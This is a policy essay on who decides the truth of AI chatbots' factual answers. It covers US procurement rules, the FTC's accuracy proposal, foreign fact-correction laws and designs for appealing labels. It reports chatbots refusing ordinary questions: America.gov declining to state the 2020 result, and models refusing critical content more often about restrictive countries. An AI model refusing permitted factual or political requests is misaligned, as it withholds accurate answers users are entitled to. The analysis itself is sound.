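The clause's requirements on truth are mainly about process. A contractor promises that it used reasonably designed methods to promote factual answers, including curated data and suitable tests, and that it will correct repeated inaccuracies. Well-kept claim records would give a developer good evidence that it kept these promises. The neutrality requirement is broader than the one in the president's order, which concerns judgments that developers build in on purpose. The department also forbids default answers that "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." Read literally, this would stop a model from saying that the Earth is round, since that disadvantages the viewpoint that it is flat. A sensible official wouldn't interpret it that way, but the clause leaves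 the interpretation to officials.

The letter doesn't cover the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories. Neither the letter nor Vought's memo requires agencies to publish findings of noncompliance, so outsiders may never learn how officials apply the rules.

Two agencies could also judge the same answer differently. The health department, whose website now calls the vaccine question open, might object to a flat "no" that the Energy Department accepts. A developer selling one model to both would be tempted to hedge, and the earlier formula for a threshold shows how strong that temptation could be. Let *C* be the expected penalty for a flat statement that annoys a customer, whether or not it is true. The flat statement is now cheaper than the hedge only when (1 − *p*)*F* + *C* < *pH*, or

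*p* > (*F* + *C*) / (*F* + *H*).

With *F* at 19 and *H* at 1, the threshold is 95 percent when *C* is zero, 97.5 percent when *C* is 0.5, and 100 percent once *C* reaches 1. At that point, a developer who only minimized costs would hedge on everything the customer disliked, however certain it was. A 1 percent chance of losing a contract worth 100 needless hedges would be enough to raise *C* to 1.

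### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about the federal government. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reported the same day that the chatbot's answers undercut many of his statements. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that the chatbot contradicted him on subjects including the 2020 election, climate change and term limits.

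The chatbot was asked that day whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, and it answered that official federal assessments hadn't found enough fraud to change the outcome. A day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections," according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users were still getting answers about the election and the attack on the Capitol while others got refusals.

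The headline on Weissert's article attributes the refusals to the White House, but AFP's report in The Straits Times says it was unclear whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. Somebody probably changed an instruction, since the new reply reads like a policy, but the public evidence doesn't show who ordered the change or why.

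The refusal is hard to call untruthful because it contains no false statement about the election, but it treats a factual question as a request for commentary. Congress counted 306 electoral votes for Joe Biden and 232 for Trump, and a reader who gets a refusal instead of those numbers may conclude that the result is a matter of opinion. The chatbot still contradicted the president on other subjects. On 30 September it rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Annual inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in 2022, compared with 14.8 percent in 1980.

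M-26-04 offers little protection against a change like this one because its penalties apply to vendors. If an agency tells its own chatbot to avoid a subject, no vendor has broken a contract, and any complaint goes to the agency that gave the instruction.

The first day's answers suggest that a government's records can be a better standard of truth than its leaders' statements. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that the chatbot generally relied on government documents even when they contradicted the administration. Statisticians at the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculate the inflation rate by a published method, whether or not the result suits the administration. Their independence has limits, because Trump fired the bureau's head in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

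### Federal action against state laws

The administration also wants to stop states from changing what models say. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. After a 2–0 vote, the FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement in July and took comments until the end of the month.

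The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the commission's reasoning. AI companies lead customers to expect a system that tries to answer accurately. A company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as correcting what it sees as historical injustices, may therefore be deceiving them, which federal law prohibits. Ordinary mistakes don't count as deception, and a company can protect itself by disclosing the goal prominently. But it can't defend an undisclosed distortion by saying a state required it, and a state law that requires deception may be invalid.

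The commission's main example is a Colorado law against discrimination by AI. Colorado has since replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the commission still objects, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The commission fears that developers will make their models less accurate to avoid being sued over unequal results.

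Suppose a bank's model predicts that 10 percent of applicants from some group will default on a loan, and the developer lowers the figure to 6 percent to satisfy a state. If 10 percent is the true rate, the change made the model less accurate. If the model had few records of the group and the true rate is 6 percent, the change corrected an error. The commission can't tell which happened just from knowing that the developer altered the output, so somebody has to find the true rate.

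In a joint comment with other groups, the digital rights organization EFF (2026) also disputes the idea of an unaltered output. It argues that turning a raw model into a useful product requires choices, so there is no purely factual stage to compare the product with. This is a strong objection to treating the unaltered model as the standard, especially since raw models repeat popular myths, but it doesn't show that all choices are equally accurate. A developer who trained a model to give the wrong winner of an election would still have distorted it.

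The proposal also faces legal objections. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, told the commission that some uses of AI are protected speech or editorial activity. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that the proposal doesn't clearly define "accuracy" or "objectivity," and expect the commission to reply that it is only policing misleading commercial claims. That reply is stronger when a company has made a specific promise about accuracy than when the commission has to infer one from what users supposedly expect.

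At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date, and the commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reports that the proposal came almost four months after the president's deadline, and objects that much of it speculates about what companies might be tempted to do.

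### China, Singapore and India

The American rules leave disputes over the truth of particular claims for later. China, Singapore and India have given officials more direct authority, though only China's rules were written for generative AI. Singapore's and India's rules apply to statements that people publish online.

| Country | Who decides | Test | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The internet regulator, using assessments that developers carry out or commission | Whether a model avoids banned content and answers test questions acceptably | General administrative appeals and lawsuits, in courts that answer to the Communist Party |
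| Singapore | Any government minister | Whether a statement of fact is false or misleading and a correction serves the public interest | The minister, then the High Court, which can rule on whether the statement is true |
| India (struck down) | A fact-check unit chosen by the central government | Whether information about the government's business is "fake or false or misleading" | No appeal within the rule, so critics had to challenge it in court |

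In April 2023, China's regulators drafted a rule requiring AI-generated content to be true and accurate. They softened it in the final measures, in force since August 2023, where they ask developers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability, a standard developers can actually meet. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values," which adds political loyalty to accuracy as a goal.

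A technical standard from 2024 sets numerical thresholds for these goals. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it is supposed to answer. The second sample has to include questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by having the model avoid politics altogether. For services such as medical information, the standard describes inaccurate content as seriously at odds with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. This is a loose consensus test, and the standard gives no rule for measuring the consensus.

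A 2019 Singapore law lets a minister order whoever published a false statement to post a correction beside it. Readers then see both, though ministers can also order the statement removed. The law counts misleading statements as false, so ministers can act against statements that fact-checkers would rate "half true." In December 2019 the manpower minister ordered an opposition party to correct its posts about jobs for local professionals, which criticized policies in the minister's own field. The party lost in the High Court, but in 2021 the country's highest court partly allowed its appeal. Courts can therefore overrule a minister on the facts, but in this case it took almost two years.

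A correction order suits a post because the post's text is fixed. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a similar order would have to change the training label or the model's instructions. Users would then see only the minister's version, without the original statement beside it.

India amended its internet rules in April 2023 so that social media companies risked losing legal protection if they kept posts flagged by a government fact-checking unit. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others sued, and two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed on the case in January 2024. One of them, Gautam Patel, objected that the government was making itself the judge in its own cause. The unit covered only claims about the central government, the subject on which its verdicts were least reliable. The government named the unit that March, and the Supreme Court suspended it a day later. In September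 a third High Court judge, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie against the rule, finding that its key terms were vague and that it violated the constitutional rights to equality and free speech.

### The case for and against a public role

Governments have some advantages over AI companies as judges of fact. Voters can remove them, and laws can force them to give reasons and submit to courts. Singapore's opposition party could take its complaint to court, but someone who thinks OpenAI has misjudged the scientific consensus on AI consciousness has no court to go to. Governments also hold the authoritative records on many subjects, including what a law says and how many people voted.

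The main argument against letting governments set the standard is that they have a stake in so many claims. A health agency is reasonably independent when it judges a drug company's advertisement, but a president's staff are not when they judge whether the president lost an election. Elections are a weak remedy, because a government that controls what voters hear about its record can influence the next election. Courts are a better one, but only if they are independent and can examine whether the claim is true, as well as whether the official followed the rules.

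A developer could sensibly accept a government body's finding when the government isn't a party to the dispute or when the body publishes its data and method. Under this rule, the developer would accept the official inflation rate and a certified vote count that courts and officials of both parties have checked, but not a minister's claim that their own policy is working. If a government orders a developer to change an answer, the claim record should name the official and the law under a separate heading from the evidence, because an order can be a reason to change the answer without being evidence that the new answer is true.

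### Speech laws and chatbots' answers

A government may also affect models without giving an order. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models are more reluctant to criticize governments that punish criticism. One of the models came from Meta, which funds the board.

The board chose ten models from six companies, and ten places to ask them about. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place, the researchers named four targets, such as the leader and the government as a whole. They wrote seven requests about each target and sent each request to every model five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, of which 476 failed for technical reasons. The researchers wrote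 in English from an Australian internet address in March 2026, with the hosting companies' optional safety filters switched off. Software sorted the replies into refusals and answers, and its results matched human reviewers' classifications 97 percent of the time.

| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
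| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify or joke about violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The five restrictive countries were among the six with the most refusals in that category, and Taiwan ranked fifth. If the two groups didn't differ, an ordering at least this lopsided would occur about 0.8 percent of the time (2 in 252). But the board picked the countries by hand, and they differ in more than their speech laws. A model may refuse because protesting in Saudi Arabia is dangerous, which is a reasonable concern for a user there but not for one in Brisbane.

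The board says it can't determine the cause and warns against trusting the models' explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at times with the explanation that it made no such material about any political leader, yet it produced all five flyers requested against Trump. The overall rates are more reliable than the figures for individual models, which conflict in places. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material, but a table lists a 25 percent refusal rate for Taiwan.

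Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, contrasts these measurements with the FTC's speculation about companies that might distort facts. The contrast is fair, but the measurements don't show factual distortion either, because a model that refuses to write a limerick about a king may still accurately describe what he did.

ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study, published in *Nature* in May, in which American academics asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. The academics attribute such differences to training text that governments have influenced, though they found no evidence that any government had set out to change chatbots' answers. Developers should therefore test each settled claim in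 several languages, since a model might state it flatly in one and hedge in another.

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish the government requests they receive and to tell users when one has affected an answer. Vought's memo already lets US agencies ask vendors what they changed to comply with the regulations of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government." That question covers changes made for China or Colorado, but not changes made for the federal government.

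## Letting people appeal a label

A user who thinks ChatGPT or Claude has a fact wrong can give the answer a thumbs-down, and US agencies must have a way for their staff to report bad answers from the models they buy. Neither guarantees a ruling. An appeal requires someone to reconsider the label under stated rules and reply to the person who objected. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to offer this for general factual claims, so a developer who wanted to offer it would have to borrow procedures from institutions that already correct their own statements.

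### Who may appeal, and on what grounds

The Information Quality Act lets "affected parties" ask US federal agencies to correct what they publish. The White House budget office (OMB 2019) explains that agencies must also offer an appeal and report on the requests every year. The rules cover almost any fact or figure from almost any agency, yet the Congressional Research Service (2004) reports that agencies received only about 35 substantive requests in fiscal year 2003.

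Businesses have more reason than most people to use such a procedure. The Salt Institute, a trade group, used one to challenge government statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. In 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the group's lawsuit, holding that the law gave it no right to accurate information.

Officials can also use the law to replace a true statement with a worse one. The CDC cited the law under its other name, the Data Quality Act, when withdrawing the statement that vaccines don't cause autism.

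Allowing only "affected" people to appeal a label on a general claim works poorly for a chatbot, because anyone who asks about the claim is affected by the answer. A developer could instead let anyone appeal but restrict the grounds for appeal.

The IPCC lets anyone report a suspected error in its publications. It adopted this protocol in 2011, after a mistake in its 2007 report on climate impacts. The report gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by an environmental group, which had taken it from a magazine article. Glaciologists objected, and the IPCC withdrew the statement in January 2010. Under the protocol, the leaders of the relevant working group investigate the suspected error, usually with the chapter's authors, and the IPCC publishes any correction.

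The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the evidence they had. It excludes research published after the report's cutoff date and differences of opinion. That suits a dated report, but people ask a chatbot what is true now, so a developer also has to accept new evidence as a ground for appeal. Other reasonable grounds would be that the claim record misstates a source, that a certifier hid a conflict of interest, or that the model's wording goes beyond the claim.

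### Who hears the appeal

An agency has 120 days to answer a request under the Information Quality Act unless the requester agrees to wait longer, as NIST (2019) confirmed for its own procedures. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *White House Moves to Strengthen Information Quality Act*, the agency should answer each argument separately, and different people should decide any appeal. The agency should also show its draft answer to the budget office, which checks that it follows the rules. The institute, which campaigns against federal regulation, wrote in its *CEI Letter to OMB* that it had received no reply to two requests it filed after the budget office set the deadline. One of the institute's lawyers told E&E News that the law still provided no direct appeal outside the agency.

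Fact-checkers generally review complaints about their own ratings. In Meta's program, a user who disputes a rating has to explain why it is wrong and link to a source, and the appeal goes to the organization that issued the rating. The International Fact-Checking Network accepts complaints that a member has broken the network's code, but it doesn't decide whether the disputed claim is true.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a user whose post a platform has removed can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complicated cases. The platform pays most of the cost, and users pay little or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision.

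The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of closed cases. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that platforms get half their decisions wrong. One large body, Appeals Centre Europe, also rules for the user by default if a platform doesn't supply the disputed post. Users choose which body to use, and each case brings in a fee, so a body that often sides with users may attract more business.

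The EU's dispute settlement bodies mostly decide whether a post broke a platform's rules, which is easier than deciding whether a drug works. A developer could have staff who weren't involved in the labeling hear a first appeal, and send a second appeal to an outside panel that includes an expert in the field. Paying the panel a fixed annual amount would remove the incentive to please either side.

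### Who has to prove what

In 2013 Texas passed the first US law for reopening convictions when the science behind them changes. The case of Neal Robbins had shown the need for it. At his trial, a medical examiner testified that the victim had died of asphyxiation. The examiner's office later changed the cause of death to "undetermined," but in 2011 the state's highest criminal court refused to overturn his conviction because the change didn't prove the original testimony false. Robbins applied again under the new law and won a new trial.

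Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 344*, prisoners who want to challenge a conviction must present scientific evidence that they couldn't have found with reasonable diligence before or during their trial. They must also show that they more likely than not wouldn't have been convicted if this evidence had been presented at trial. Judges consider whether the relevant scientific knowledge or method has changed. In 2015 legislators made clear that this includes a change of mind by the state's own expert.

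The Texas Defender Service (2026), which represents prisoners, counted 91 applications decided by February 2026. The court granted 17 (19 percent) and rejected at least 37 on procedural grounds without considering the science. It granted none of the 35 from people sentenced to death. Eleven of the first 15 successes involved DNA, which can identify another culprit, while discrediting most other methods only removes some of the prosecution's evidence. The group argues that judges in effect demand proof of innocence, which is more than the law requires. The low success rate could also mean many applications were weak, but there is no way to know this for those the court rejected without examining the evidence.

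Someone who appeals a "settled" label should have to give a specific reason to doubt the claim, but should not have to prove the claim false. The developer would then have to show that the claim still passes the threshold. If the threshold is 95 percent and new evidence lowers the claim's probability to 80 percent, the model should start hedging, even though the claim is still probably true.

Robert Roberson's case shows how long a ruling can take. A Texas jury convicted him in 2003 of murdering his two-year-old daughter, Nikki, after doctors attributed her condition to shaken baby syndrome. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Reveals Texas Junk Science Statute Fails to Adequately Provide Relief*, his lawyers later argued at a hearing that illness and unsuitable medicines explained her condition, but the courts rejected his claim in 2023. In October 2024 a judge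 stopped his execution less than two hours before it was due. A year later, the state's highest criminal court stopped his execution again, a week before the new date (Davies, 2026).

The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2025) asked the trial court to decide only whether its 2024 decision granting Andrew Roark a new trial in a similar case entitles Roberson to relief too. A summary by TDCAA (2025), the Texas prosecutors' association, quotes Judge Parker's view that the status of shaken baby syndrome doesn't matter because Nikki died of blunt-force trauma. But Judge Finley argued that it was a shaken-baby case, and the presiding judge would have granted a new trial immediately.

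Part of the wider scientific dispute also comes from wording. "Violent shaking can cause these brain injuries" is a different claim from "these injuries prove that someone shook the child." The American Academy of Pediatrics still defends the first, while much of the criticism concerns the second. Anyone appealing a claim record should identify the exact sentence they dispute, and the record should list the other claims that depend on that sentence.

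KTBB's *Court to review Roberson's case* (2026) reported in April that a judge had agreed to re-evaluate the evidence. The state then missed a June deadline and asked for more time, according to KTBB's *New development for death row inmate*. On 4 December Roberson's lawyers told the court that another shaken-baby case, against Chandler Horak, had been dismissed in September. KTBB's *Roberson's lawyers push for new hearing* reports that the lawyers want a conference to set dates for an evidentiary hearing. Roberson is still waiting for that hearing almost 14 months after the court halted his execution. A developer could avoid such delays by automatically passing an appeal to the outside panel when the staff miss their deadline.

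### Meta's list of 80 banned claims

In 2022 Meta was still removing posts that made any of about 80 claims about COVID-19, such as that 5G networks spread the virus or that vaccines make people magnetic. That July its president of global affairs asked the Oversight Board whether the policy was still appropriate (Clegg, 2022, *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*).

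The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, published in April 2023, reports that Meta relied entirely on health authorities to decide which claims were false when it compiled its list of banned claims. In the correspondence the board saw, Meta asked an authority about claims it had noticed on its platforms. When it asked whether COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, the authority answered that there was "no evidence" that they do, but mentioned reports of heart inflammation after vaccination, a qualification that a list of banned claims can't express.

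Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million posts under the policy and restored 1.3 million on appeal. That is about 5 percent of removals, but it isn't an error rate, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had capacity. The appeals concerned individual posts, and a user whose post did make a listed claim had no regular way to argue that the claim shouldn't be on the list.

The board took 181 public comments, heard from about 100 people at roundtables and asked Meta 50 written questions. It didn't rule on any of the 80 claims. It accepted that Meta could remove dangerous falsehoods during a global emergency, but found that the company hadn't checked with the health authorities whether their earlier answers still held.

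The board therefore asked Meta to reassess every claim for both falsity and danger, and to stop removing any that no longer met the standard. It wanted Meta to

- consult virologists, misinformation researchers and free-speech experts as well as health officials,
- announce a schedule, such as a review every three or six months,
- let people and organizations challenge individual claims,
- give the board its reasons for each decision, including any part that governments played, and
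- publish a log of changes to the list.

These were requests because the opinion was non-binding, as Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board* noted. The World Health Organization ended the global emergency two weeks after the opinion came out. In *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, Meta replied that it would not review the claims one by one because the board's request had assumed a continuing emergency. It also declined to create a public process for challenging the claims, saying this would take more resources than its existing consultations.

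Meta agreed to define "false" as false on the best evidence available when it last evaluated the policy. It promised to archive the old claims but did not firmly commit to keeping a full log of changes. It refused to send appeals against fact-checks to a different fact-checker, because there were too few fact-checkers and it wanted them to spend their time on viral posts. Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries* reports that the policy stopped applying in the United States and other places without a declared emergency. Where an emergency remained, Meta would remove claims still in circulation, but only from posts brought to its attention.

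Meta had a fair point about the emergency, since its power to remove posts under this policy depended on one, but a claim is true or false whether or not there is an emergency. Because Meta dropped most of the bans without reviewing the list, its users never learned which of the 80 claims, if any, it had been wrong to ban. An AI developer still has to decide whether such claims are false, because people will keep asking its model whether vaccines cause heart attacks.

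### False statements about individuals

Most people a model might describe will never have an entry in a register of settled claims, but they may still need an urgent correction if the model generates a claim that they committed a crime.

European data protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. A company generally has one month to respond, or three for complicated requests. The person can require the company to restrict its use of the data while it checks a disputed fact. Anyone dissatisfied with the response can complain to a national regulator.

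In April 2024 Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, tested these rights by filing a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to Noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted murderer of two of his children. He had never been accused of such a crime, but the story correctly gave his hometown and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating it after OpenAI added web search, though noyb argued that the false data could still be in the model. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision. The law is also unsettled, because European regulators have said that whether a trained model contains personal data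 depends on the case.

In the United States, people have sued for defamation. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI because the journalist hadn't believed the answer, ChatGPT had warned him about errors, and Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the answer had harmed him. Walters also hadn't asked for a correction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages.

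The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. This is a worrying way to resolve an appeal. Starbuck deserved a correction, but the mistake about him didn't justify giving him influence over the model's other answers.

Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over other false accusations, and Google asked the court to dismiss the case the next month. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has also sued Google. It alleges that it lost customers because an AI summary in Google's search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Both cases were unresolved in late 2025, and no American defamation case about an AI's statements appeared to have reached a jury by then.

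Defamation law can't replace an appeals procedure, because lawsuits are slow and expensive and the law doesn't cover false statements about general subjects such as peanuts. But a developer that ignores a specific warning about a false statement will find it harder to argue in court that the next one was an honest mistake. Developers should therefore keep a dated record of every complaint about a false statement concerning a person, and of what they did in response.

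### What the model says while an appeal is pending

When someone appeals the label on a general claim, the model should keep its answer until a reviewer finds a serious case for changing it. Otherwise, anyone could make the model hedge just by filing an appeal. Once a reviewer finds such a case, the model could still give the answer but mention the specific challenge.

Journals do something similar with an *expression of concern*, a notice that readers should be careful with a paper while editors investigate. These notices are useful because retraction is slow. In 2013 Grant Steen and colleagues found that journals had taken nearly three years on average to retract a paper. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Wakefield's paper, although ten of his coauthors had withdrawn its interpretation in 2004.

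Accusations against individuals need the opposite default. If a private person denies that they killed their children, the model should stop repeating the accusation at once, because little is lost by leaving it out for a month. Politicians could abuse this rule to hide real convictions, so the model should still be allowed to report what a court record shows, with its source. The developer can block an answer the same day, even if removing it from the trained model takes much longer.

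When an appeal ends, the developer should publish the disputed sentence, the grounds for the appeal, the evidence, the decision and the reasons for it, and link them to the claim record. For appeals about private people, it should publish only totals, since a public correction could spread the accusation further.

### How many successful appeals would be mistakes

If certification is careful, few settled claims will be false, so few appeals will be valid and even a good reviewer will change many labels by mistake. Suppose people file 1,000 appeals, each against a different claim, and 20 of those claims are false. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time grants 18 of the 20 valid appeals but also 98 of the 980 invalid ones, so 98 of the 116 changes, or 84 percent, are mistakes.

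A developer could require each appeal to include evidence that isn't already in the claim record. Suppose this requirement stops 90 percent of invalid appeals and 10 percent of valid ones. Only 116 of the 1,000 appeals then reach the reviewer, who upholds about 16 valid and 10 invalid ones. Having a second, independent reviewer confirm every change instead gives the same result, but the first reviewer still has to read all 1,000 appeals.

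The last column of the table gives the total harm from the remaining errors, assuming that a successful appeal makes the model hedge and that stating a false proposition flatly is 19 times as bad as hedging on a true one.

| Procedure | Valid appeals upheld | Invalid appeals upheld | Changes that are mistakes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 0 | 0 | None | 380 |
| One reviewer | 18 | 98 | 84% | 136 |
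| New evidence, one reviewer | 16.2 | 9.8 | 38% | 82 |
| Two reviewers | 16.2 | 9.8 | 38% | 82 |
| New evidence, two reviewers | 14.6 | 1.0 | 6% | 104 |

The strictest procedure makes the fewest mistaken changes, but it isn't the best because it leaves more than five false claims in place. If a flat falsehood is 99 times as bad as a needless hedge, a single reviewer does best, even though 84 percent of the reviewer's changes are mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable only because each one makes the model hedge on something true. If a successful appeal made the model assert the opposite, the single reviewer would create 98 new flat falsehoods. A successful appeal should therefore remove a claim from the register without adding the opposite claim, which would need its own certifiers.

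A second review also helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's 98 errors, 49 invalid appeals succeed, and 75 percent of the label changes are wrong.

AI could make this much harder by writing appeals in bulk. Suppose a campaign raises the number of appeals to 100,000, while the number of valid ones stays at 20. One reviewer would uphold nearly 10,000 invalid appeals, and if each led to a separate change, the total harm would be about 26 times the harm with no appeals. Reading all 100,000 at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The new-evidence requirement might also stop working, because a language model can easily find or invent a citation that isn't in the record.

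But most appeals in such a campaign would repeat the same arguments, so a developer could group them by claim and evidence and decide each argument once. The vaccine court similarly used a few test cases to examine the theories behind more than 5,000 claims. If the 100,000 appeals contained 1,000 distinct arguments, the reviewers would have the workload shown in the table. Software can check whether a cited study exists before anyone reads the appeal. The EU's rules also require platforms to warn people who frequently file plainly unfounded complaints, then suspend the handling of their complaints.

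A developer shouldn't reject an appeal just because an AI wrote it. Someone who has noticed a mistake about a drug may not know how to search the medical literature, and a chatbot can help them find the trial that proves it.
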